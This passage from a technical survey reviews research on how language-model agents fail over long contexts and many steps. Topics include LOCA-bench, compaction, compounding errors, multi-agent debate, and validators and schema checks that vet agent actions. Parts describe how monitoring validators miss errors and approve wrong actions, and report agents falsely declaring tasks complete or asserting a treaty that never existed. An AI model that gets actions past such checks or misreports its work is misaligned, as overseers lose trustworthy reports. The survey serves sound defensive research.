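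The researchers also blocked the model's attention to the irrelevant tokens, leaving it only the evidence and the question. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. The irrelevant tokens could no longer compete for attention, but the evidence was still far from the question, so distance might explain the drop. However, accuracy also dropped when the researchers left the irrelevant text in place and moved the evidence directly before the question. Neither competition for attention nor distance can explain both results.

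The effect is clearest in the two small open models, while the commercial models gave uneven results. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on mathematics problems and nothing on simple sums. Gemini gained 6.2 points on the same problems. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on general knowledge but only about 5 or 6 on the other tasks, which suggests a specific fault rather than a general loss of reasoning. Claude's printed results for simple sums and for coding are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error.

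As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model first recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt containing that evidence and the question. This raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER by up to 4%.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues that finding the fact is still the main difficulty in question answering. It uses hidden facts from NoLiMa and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. Its disagreement with Du and colleagues may come partly from the tasks, since they made the evidence as easy to find as they could, in one block at the start, while NoLiMa makes it hard to find. *MWE-ECL* (2026), a test of eight newer models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, supports the view that finding a fact is not enough. It reports that models sometimes follow what the nearby words suggest even when they can recover distant context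 that contradicts it.

Researchers often call the general decline with length "context rot", which is also the title of a 2025 technical report by the company Chroma.

### LOCA-bench

The tests above mostly give the model all its text at once, while an agent builds up its context as it calls tools and reads the results. Records of ordinary agent runs can't show whether long contexts cause failures, because an agent in trouble takes more steps, which add more text. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that on GAIA, a test for general assistants, one Qwen model's successful runs averaged 45.6K tokens and its failed runs 64.7K.

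*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) controls context length by changing the agent's environment while keeping the instructions the same. In one task, an agent must read a student's course website and emails and enter all the final exams in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails from templates, and a researcher can set the number of each. The program can also add complications, such as courses with no exam or irrelevant announcements. A script measures the environment's size by making the tool calls needed to complete the task and counting the tokens in the results.

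The benchmark has 15 such tasks and seven sizes from 8K to 256K. Each task has five random versions at every size, which gives 75 runs per model and size. The agents work with local copies of services such as email, calendars and online shops, so the researchers control all the data. A program then compares the environment's final state with the correct one, and the run either passes or fails.

| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
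|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

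Claude Opus 4.5 was far ahead at 8K, but GPT-5.2 overtook it at 128K. These models date from late 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the failure rates of today's best agents.

Part of the decline comes from truncation, because the researchers cut off the oldest text when a context exceeded a model's window. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a window of 130K tokens and Claude Opus 4.5 has 200K, so both could lose information in the largest environments. Gemini 3 Flash has a window of more than a million tokens, and its runs in the 128K environments averaged about 101K. Truncation can't explain why its score still fell by two thirds between the 8K and 128K environments.

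The amount of work may also grow with the length of the context. If an agent has to enter a student's exams, for example, more courses mean more entries, and one wrong entry can fail the whole run. LOCA-bench keeps the instructions fixed but does not separate the effect of length from that of workload. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) argues that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes such declines in performance.

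Zeng and colleagues describe several types of failure that they rarely saw in short contexts, and illustrate each with a case:

- **Weaker reasoning across sources.** In the exam task, an agent used the announcements on the course website but ignored the exam details in the emails. It also never opened the page that would have shown which exam belonged to which course.
- **Forgotten instructions.** An agent had to record its results in an existing file without changing the column names. It never looked at the file and used different names.
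- **Stopping early.** An agent had to find all the products in an online shop that met certain criteria. Its tool returned the first 100 products, none of which qualified, and the agent concluded that no product in the shop did. The shop had more than 200.
- **Values copied wrongly.** An agent correctly read that a machine had a vibration level of 1.61 at a certain time. Later, when it recorded the same reading, it wrote 2.46.

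The last error is a hallucinated action, because the number the agent writes contradicts its history. The product search is harder to classify. The agent reported truthfully on what it had read, but its assumption that it had read everything had no support in its context.

The averages also show that the agents failed to keep looking. Most models made more tool calls as the environments grew to 96K, but beyond that size the number stayed roughly level, so the agents read a shrinking share of the information the task required.

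### Web agents with long histories

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested whether an agent could return to an old task after doing other things. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, the first might ask for hotels near an airport and the second for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached between 25K and 150K tokens. They also set the browser to the last page of the last unrelated task, so the agent had to work out which website to go back to. To succeed, the agent had to pass every checkpoint on a fixed list, such as opening a particular page.

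Without the inserted records, the agents succeeded in 40–50% of runs. At 150K, the success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 46.2% to 21.2% for o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. The paper's summary reports a drop to less than 10%, which is true of GPT-4.1 but not o4-mini.

The original data suggest that failures of retrieval contributed more to these results than one review of agent failures concludes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) attributes the results mainly to agents that lost track of the goal and repeated useless actions. Averaged over the context lengths, however, GPT-4.1 never returned to the right website in 72.0% of its runs. The same happened in 48.0% of Claude 3.7's runs and 40.9% of o4-mini's, and it was the most common outcome for all three models. Only Llama 4 more often returned to the right website but failed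 to finish the task.

Both descriptions can fit the same run, since an agent that has forgotten its task may well repeat useless actions until it runs out of steps. In many cases the agent continued the most recent unrelated task. For instance, one agent kept searching for restaurants on Yelp when it should have looked for a map of a Six Flags park in Mexico. Some agents remembered only part of the task. One went back to the right cruise company's website but forgot the port and destination, ran a general search and declared the task finished.

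The drop overstates the effect of length alone, because the longer histories added a misleading starting page as well as extra text. In the comparison runs, the agent had just finished the first part and had no unrelated website to leave. The tasks are also somewhat artificial, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. Few people would ask an agent to open a product page and then make a separate request to find the price.

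### Compaction

A long enough task will overflow any context window, which is why many agents use compaction. The agent's model writes a summary of the work so far, the summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there. Some systems do this when the window is nearly full, and others at fixed intervals.

Compaction made little difference in LOCA-bench. In the 128K environments, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 21.3% to 24.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 13.3%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 38.7% to 36.0%. Each change amounts to two runs out of 75. Keeping unnecessary text out of the context worked better. When agents could write short programs that called the tools and returned only the final result, GPT-5.2's score rose to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's to 24.0%. Such a program can also go through every page of a product catalogue without stopping early.

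A compaction summary may leave out something the agent needs. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on a research question whose answer was "Medusa mushroom". To find it, the agent had to verify and combine four facts, including the mushroom's genus and a link to the film-maker Ray Harryhausen. A summary triggered at a fixed interval interrupted this reasoning and erased the facts the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom".

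The same researchers tracked a small model, Qwen3-4B, through 12 rounds of fixed-interval summaries on difficult mathematics problems. After a summary, the model's answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, which raised accuracy from 38.9% to 41.4%. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy to 52.9%, but a real agent couldn't follow that rule because it wouldn't know which answers were right. Some of the changes may also have been due to chance rather than missing facts, since a model can give a different answer when it attempts a problem again.

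Li and colleagues' own method prompts the model at regular intervals to decide whether to summarize. The model uses a short list of conditions to decide: it should summarize when it has finished part of the task and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation. It must quote evidence from its work for each condition. This method raised Qwen3-4B's score to 45.5% on the same problems. The list was essential, because models that had only a summarizing tool often used it at bad moments or not at all. Li and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably tell without guidance when their context is deteriorating.

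A summary can also fail for technical reasons. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested summaries did not fit the space available. The system then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. WarAgent's Board is less prone to these problems because it keeps treaties in fixed fields instead of relying on a model to mention them in a summary.

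### What this means for validators

None of these experiments tested a validator. But a validator that is a language model uses its context through the same mechanism as the agent, so there is no reason to expect it to avoid the same errors. If it reads the agent's full history, it has to find one vibration reading among thousands, or notice that nobody requested an alliance. It may also mistake 100 products for the whole catalogue, as the agent did. If the validator runs on the same model and reads the same text, it is especially likely to repeat the agent's mistake and approve the action. In AgentHallu, GPT-5 found the responsible step much less often in long trajectories than in short ones, which also suggests that longer histories make errors harder to catch.

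A developer can give the validator a shorter context that contains only the proposed action, the relevant rules and the evidence for the action. Choosing the evidence is then difficult. If the agent chooses it, the agent will probably leave out whatever it has overlooked. If the validator receives the agent's compacted summary, it can't see facts that the summary omitted, so it might approve an action that those facts rule out, or refuse a correct action because the evidence for it is missing.

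Saving every tool result outside the context solves part of this problem. An ordinary program could then look up the machine and the time, find 1.61 and reject 2.46, however long the agent had been working. It could also compare the number of products the agent had read with the total in the shop, if the shop's tools report one.

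## How errors accumulate over steps and spread between agents

One wrong vibration reading can spoil a whole maintenance report, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to make such a mistake. A simple model shows how quickly the risk grows. Let r be the agent's per-step reliability, the probability that it performs one step correctly, and let H be the task's horizon, the number of dependent steps it requires. The agent has to get the first step right, then the second, and so on to the last, so

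P(success) = r × r × … × r = r^H

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the length of task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln r

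At a per-step success rate of r = 0.99, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of about 69 steps, and at 0.995, on tasks of about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles this task length, although a single-step test would show an improvement of only half a percentage point. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

Using r^H assumes that r stays the same throughout the task, whatever happened in earlier steps, and that the agent never recovers, so a single error ruins the task. There is evidence that errors make further errors more likely, which would make r^H too high for long tasks, and also that agents notice and repair their mistakes, which would make it too low.

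### How fast agents fail as tasks grow

Shubhra Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tests nine models on four kinds of task whose length the experimenter can set exactly, and analyses 10,664 trajectories. In three of the tasks, the agent processes a stream of operations to keep account balances, follow one variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, it must follow a hidden chain for a fixed number of hops. It can find the next node only by inspecting the current one with a tool call, so it can't plan the route in advance. A program can determine the right answer to every task, so no model has to judge the results.

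Mittal fitted three types of curve to the results for each of 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, r^H, fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, the model stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Of the three streamed tasks, string editing caused the steepest decline, because one wrong edit corrupts every later version of the string.

The hidden chain caused the most severe failures. The table shows how often six of the models reached the target.

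| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

In several of these rows, success seems to drop suddenly rather than decline geometrically. For Qwen2.5 72B, a success rate of 13% at 16 hops implies a per-step reliability of about 0.88. At that reliability, the formula gives 36% at 8 hops, far below the 87% Mittal measured. A developer who tested this model on four hops would have no warning of the drop. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each entry probably comes from about 15 runs, and chance may explain why Qwen2.5 7B did better at 16 hops than at 4.

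Reliability also fell within tasks. On long trajectories, the models performed 58% of steps correctly in the first third and 44% in the last third, so r was not constant. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it. In 21% of trajectories, the agent wrote something the program could not read as a valid action, and this became more common as tasks grew longer. A program can detect an unreadable action immediately, but a readable action that is wrong causes no error message, and the agent builds on it.

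### Steps or context length

Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, based on an experiment that gave agents the same streamed operations in three ways. In the natural version, the agent received one operation per turn and kept the full history. The compressed version used the same number of turns but showed the agent only a shortened history. The padded version gave the agent all the operations in a single turn.

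Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success (the probability of success divided by that of failure) by about 36% in the natural version and 50% in the compressed one. Mittal reasons that shortening the contexts should have helped if their length were to blame. In the padded version, the odds fell by about 33% per doubling, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate in the natural version, although the agents did worse overall. The decline therefore does not depend on spreading the work over many turns.

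The compressed version is a poor test of context length because it removes information as well as text, including, as Mittal acknowledges, the record of the agent's earlier reasoning. Losing that record could cause the damage by itself, as it did when a summary left out the facts an agent had verified about the Medusa mushroom.

These tasks also used at most 32 short operations, so their contexts were presumably far shorter than the 128K-token environments of LOCA-bench. Step count may explain most of the decline at that scale, but length could still have a separate effect in much longer contexts. Du and colleagues found such an effect when they added only blank space to a problem and left its steps unchanged.

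Mittal's tasks are synthetic, and most of the models were old when the paper appeared in September 2026. The strongest were DeepSeek-V3 and two open models with about 70 billion parameters each. Mittal says every model must eventually fail because none has a per-step reliability of 1. This follows from the formula but gives little idea of when failure will matter. At a reliability of 0.9999, an agent would succeed half the time on a task of about 6,900 steps.

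### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues investigated why reliability falls during a task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. These models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

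The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the task went on, so the models were making new errors more often as well as carrying old ones forward. Either the growing context made the task harder, or the models made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with no errors in the record, which they attribute to context length. It fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, so after a record full of mistakes it is likely to make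 another.

Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but not errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

The Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, however, had the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer to their previous answers, which may be why those answers had no effect. Their training, which rewards them for solving tasks, may also help by making them less likely to simply continue the text they are given.

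Asking Gemma 3 models to recheck their total at every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and made their performance collapse more sharply later. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better, because it then saw fewer of its old mistakes.

Mittal's compressed version had the opposite result, perhaps because the tasks differ. A running total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so the researchers could safely delete the history. This is rarely true of an agent's work. For example, deleting an agent's failed clicks may also delete the record of which buttons it has already tried.

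Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs in realistic work. They estimate that agents repeated earlier mistakes until the task failed in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (an online shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). This is weaker evidence than the rewritten histories, because the estimates are judgements based on other researchers' notes and an agent can repeat a mistake for many reasons.

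*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models do much worse over several turns of ordinary conversation than in a single turn, and that they similarly fail to recover after going wrong. Mittal's padded version put everything in one turn but did not produce a comparable benefit. However, every operation in Mittal's tasks is fully specified when it arrives, whereas a person in conversation may leave out details until later.

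### Early choices that cannot be undone

Some steps matter much more than others, which r^H does not account for. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied this with questions that an agent answers by following links in a network of facts, for instance from a person to a birthplace and then to a country. They compared three ways for the agent to choose a link: taking the one that looked best at that moment, keeping several of the best-looking partial routes, or simulating where each link would lead before choosing.

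Agents that judged only the next link often fell into what the researchers call myopic traps, links that look good but lead away from the answer. Keeping several routes helped little, because the correct one could look unpromising at the start and be dropped. All three methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first choice, and all three failed when the forced choice was a trap.

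A short proof shows why better scoring of single steps can't guarantee success. Suppose an agent prefers action A to action B because A has the higher immediate score. One can construct an environment in which A leads to a total reward of zero and B leads to an arbitrarily large reward, and the agent will still choose A every time. An agent that simulates one step further can avoid this mistake if the difference in reward appears by that step.

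The proof shows only that such environments exist, not that they are common. The experiments mostly used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a setting where the agent knew exactly what each action would do. An agent that sends an email usually can't simulate the reply that reliably. The recovery results are also hard to reconcile. Agents that simulated ahead often recovered from ordinary errors at any stage, but none recovered from a forced trap, so the traps must have been unusually severe.

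A checker that judges one action at a time can make the same mistake, because the harm from an admissible action, such as a declaration of war in WarAgent, may not appear until several rounds later.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined failures on more realistic tasks with a benchmark called HORIZON, which covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed click 50 times does not make the task longer. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, then collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models.

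Success stayed fairly stable as the first subtasks were added, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in website tasks and later in operating system and database tasks, while robot tasks became much harder with even a small extension. If every subtask had the same length and the same per-step reliability, each added subtask would cut success by the same proportion, with no stable period at the start. The plots do not test the formula exactly, because they measure task length in subtasks, and the number of actions per subtask varies.

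HORIZON sorts failures into seven types, one of which is history error accumulation. For example, an agent working with a database creates an intermediate table but forgets to exclude deleted records. It uses this table in all its later analyses, so every result is too high. The later queries are correct in themselves, so checking each of those queries alone would not reveal the error.

In another type of error, the agent stops following a rule that is still in its context. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on them as part of a clean-up. The researchers distinguish this from cases in which the rule has dropped out of the context. A validator can catch the error by storing the rule separately and checking every proposed action against it.

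A language model assigned the failure types, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 40 trajectories. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 between the model and the person and 0.61 between two human experts. The researchers attribute 72.5% of failures to the course of the task, including planning errors and misread instructions, and 27.5% to the agent's design, including its memory. These shares are approximate because the researchers checked few examples and the categories can overlap.

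### Evidence that agents recover

The best agents could hardly complete the work they now do if they never recovered from errors. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

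METR's time horizon measures human working time, not an agent's steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a 16-hour task requires 1,000 dependent actions. Without recovery, an agent would need a per-step reliability of at least 0.9993 to succeed half the time. More plausibly, the agent makes many mistakes and repairs most of them. Repair is easier in software work than in adding numbers from memory, because the agent can see from a failed test or an error message that something is wrong. If an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.99 repaired nine out of ten errors, its success rate on 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%.

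Reasoning also lets models do more without feedback. In another of Sinha and colleagues' tests, models had to add as many numbers as possible in a single turn while remaining at least 80% accurate. DeepSeek-V3 and other models that answered without reasoning first managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The reasoning models' counts far exceed the 16 hops at which Mittal's agents failed, although adding numbers is much simpler than using tools.

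Most work requires an agent to succeed more than half the time. METR also reports an 80% time horizon. If success followed r^H, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. Kwa, West and colleagues found a wider gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent fails some short tasks that require something it can't do.

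### From one agent to another

When agents work together, an error in one agent's output becomes part of another's input. In WarAgent, Britain mentioned a treaty that did not exist, and Russia promised to honour it, which gave Britain a reason to believe that the treaty existed.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, the most widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. They analysed 1,642 trajectories from seven such systems' frameworks and sorted failures into 14 types in three groups. Faults in the system's design, such as an agent failing to recognize that its task is complete, make up 44.2% of failures. Breakdowns between agents, such as an agent proceeding without asking for clarification it needs, make up about 32%.

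The remaining 23.5% are failures of verification. In 6.2% of cases the system stopped before the task was finished, in 8.2% it checked the result incompletely or not at all, and in 9.1% it checked but reached the wrong verdict. Wrong checks were at least as common as missing or incomplete ones, so adding a checker may only replace missing checks with wrong ones.

Cemri and colleagues found that many existing verifiers were superficial. When they added a check of whether the result met the task's overall objective, success improved by 15.6%. This supports adding a better check, but theirs ran after the work was done, so the finding does not show how well a secretary agent would check each action before it is taken.

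*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a later application of MAST, also suggests that wrong checks matter. It compared failed and successful trajectories of agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failures and 14% of the successes. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 94% and 50%. No other type of failure distinguished failed from successful trajectories as clearly. The gap comes partly from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has checked incorrectly. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successes also contained a wrong check.

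These percentages depend on who assigns the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional models the final responses of multi-agent systems and the correct answers. The models often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but gave different reasons for the failures.

MAST's frameworks also let agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each have a private context, as WarAgent's countries do. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur in these teams. They have other failures instead, such as records that differ between agents and actions based on another agent's unchecked confirmation. The paper's classification also includes "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem but nothing changes. A checker therefore needs to be able to stop an action as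 well as find the error.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Developers sometimes have several agents debate a question, hoping they will correct one another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round. The agents used open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and answered questions on topics such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming.

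The researchers compared these debates with 500 that ended correctly. A model labeled the successful debates without knowing their outcome. The table shows how often several kinds of error appeared in each group.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement before checking the evidence | 20% | 71% |
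| A wrong view of the question that persists | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to correct an error | 37% | 94% |

Successful groups made reasoning errors as often as failed ones but corrected their errors more often. In the first round, most errors were individual mistakes in reasoning. In the second, after agents had read one another's answers, reasoning errors became less common and premature agreement became more common. Later rounds often reinforced the wrong answer.

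Agents that agreed too early in a debate later ignored a tool's result 2.8 times as often as agents in comparable debates, and ignored a correction 1.6 times as often. Pitre and colleagues note that these patterns do not establish that early agreement caused the later errors. A hard question could lead to both.

Debate also improved accuracy overall, from 39% for the initial majorities to 56% for the groups at the end, counting both successful and failed debates. About a third of the majorities that started wrong moved to the right answer, while only about 9% of those that started right became wrong. Ethics was the one exception, with the share of correct answers falling from 70.5% to 61.5% as agents gave up correct answers under the influence of others.

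Single agents with the right answer had less success. When a minority was correct at the start, the group suppressed its answer more than twice as often as it adopted it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern among agents that criticized one another's forecasts. It also describes a team of agents that worked in sequence. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the team produced a confident forecast based on little evidence.

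When Pitre and colleagues increased a debate team from three agents to seven, reasoning errors became less common but minority views were suppressed more often, and the overall failure rate did not change significantly. Giving the agents a search tool to find evidence made a much larger difference, reducing the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

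Teams whose agents all used the same model communicated more smoothly but more often failed to correct errors, perhaps because the agents tended to miss the same ones. A secretary should not treat an agent's confidence as evidence that it is right, since the agents in these debates became more confident even when they were wrong.

These findings come from debates about questions in which no agent acts until the end. An agent that changes files or sends messages during the task may make its early errors permanent.

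### How team structure changes the risk

The r^H model also applies to agents working in parallel. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job and make an error 5% of the time. If any error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, eight times the rate for one agent. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, each agent's effective error rate falls to 1.25% and the team fails about 12% of the time.

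*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tests several team structures. Independent agents work separately and a program combines their answers, so no agent can correct another. In a centralized team, a coordinating agent compares the others' reasoning before combining it. In a decentralized team, the agents challenge one another in rounds of debate. A hybrid team combines central coordination with communication between agents. The hybrid teams had a coordination overhead of 515%, compared with 285% for the centralized teams, but showed no statistically significant gain.

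The best-known result of that research is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains the difference with a model like the one above, in which amplification is the team's failure probability divided by a single agent's. If the agents' errors are independent and the coordinator catches a fixed share of them, the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 implies that it catches roughly three quarters.

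However, the large figures do not fit this definition well. Under the model, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent, and the published tests used teams of up to nine, which would limit amplification to nine. An amplification of 17.2 would also require a single agent that fails less than 6% of the time, since no probability can exceed 100%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* elsewhere gives an amplification of 4.6% for independent teams, which must measure something different. The comparison supports the idea that checking between agents limits the spread of errors, but the multipliers cannot reliably predict how often another system will fail.

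Unlike a secretary, a coordinator can compare the outputs of different agents. In WarAgent, Britain's secretary could have found that Britain's record contained no treaty with Russia, but it had no access to Russia's record to check whether the two agreed. A central program with a list of every treaty could have checked both countries' messages against the same facts.

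## Checking the format of an action

A program that holds a list of every treaty can check a country's proposal only if it can read the proposal. Many agents therefore write their actions as JSON, and a secretary's first task is to check that an action has the right form. Suppose that France's agent, in a game like WarAgent, offers Germany ten years of peace:

```
{"action": "Present Peace Agreement",
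 "target": "German Empire",
 "terms": "Both armies withdraw to the old border.",
 "years": 10}
```

A schema is a machine-readable description of what such an object must contain. Most developers write schemas in a standard language called JSON Schema. One for this action could be:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "action": {"const": "Present Peace Agreement"},
   "target": {"type": "string"},
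   "terms":  {"type": "string"},
   "years":  {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}},
 "required": ["action", "target", "terms", "years"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

A string is any piece of text, and the last line forbids fields that the schema does not list. A complete game would have one schema for each action.

Three programs can now examine the offer. A parser turns the text into data and fails if the text is not JSON. A schema check tests whether the data matches the schema. A lookup searches the game's current records for the target country.

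| Defect | Example | Parser | Schema check | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown action name | "Offer Peace" | misses it | catches it | misses it |
| Missing field | no "terms" | misses it | catches it | misses it |
| Wrong type | "years": "ten" | misses it | catches it | misses it |
| Nonexistent country | "target": "Italy" | misses it | misses it | catches it |

The parser misses all four because each faulty offer is still well-formed JSON. It would catch a missing quotation mark or bracket. The schema check accepts "Italy" because it is text, although Italy is not one of the eight countries in the game. The check would catch this error too if a developer listed the eight names in the schema. If countries could drop out of the game, a program would have to rebuild that list from the current records every round.

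### Validate and retry

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to let the agent write freely and check the result. If the reply doesn't parse or doesn't match the schema, the program sends the agent an error message, such as "years: 'ten' is not an integer", and asks for a new reply, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Retrying works well for small formatting errors. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Haiku reformat replies that a parser could not read, and scores improved in JSON and in YAML, a similar format. But every retry takes time and costs money, and the next attempt may also fail. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* makes this argument on behalf of .txt, a company that sells an alternative.

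In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to parsing problems, including malformed JSON and missing fields. They draw on experience with CUGA, an IBM system with several agents. In one case, a field was named "applications" in an input but "available_apps" in the schema.

The IBM team responded with a series of parsers. The first accepts only output that matches the schema exactly, and later ones try to repair the text. This made parsing more dependable, but repair involves guessing. A program can safely add a missing final bracket, but if it fills in a missing country, it could produce a valid action that the agent did not choose.

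### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. A language model produces one token at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities. Before each choice, a program called a grammar engine works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema and blocks all the others. In outline:

```
text = empty
repeat:
    allowed = tokens that may follow text under the schema
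    p = the model's probability for each token
    set p to 0 for every token not in allowed
    rescale p so that it adds up to 1
    pick the next token according to p
    if it is the end marker, stop
    add it to text
```

The engine first converts the schema into rules it can apply quickly. Some engines do most of this work before the model starts, while others do it token by token.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each value is one token, and that after writing `"years": ` the model gives a probability of 60% to "ten" in quotation marks, 30% to 10 and 10% to 100. The schema requires a whole number, so the engine sets the probability of "ten" to zero. The other two add up to 40%, and dividing by this total gives 75% for 10 and 25% for 100, which makes the wrong number more likely as well as the right one.

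If the engine applies the schema correctly and the model reaches the end marker, the output is guaranteed to satisfy the schema. The guarantee does not hold if the reply reaches its maximum length, because it then stops in the middle of the object and the JSON can't be parsed. It also does not hold if the schema uses a feature that the engine does not support. Output that satisfies the schema can still be nonsensical, such as a peace offer to a country with which France is not at war.

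### How well engines follow a schema

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on schemas from real software. The collection of nearly 10,000 includes descriptions of function calls, settings files and schemas from public code on GitHub. The researchers recorded how many schemas each engine accepted without an error and how many led to valid output. The compliance rate, which is the second number divided by the first, estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

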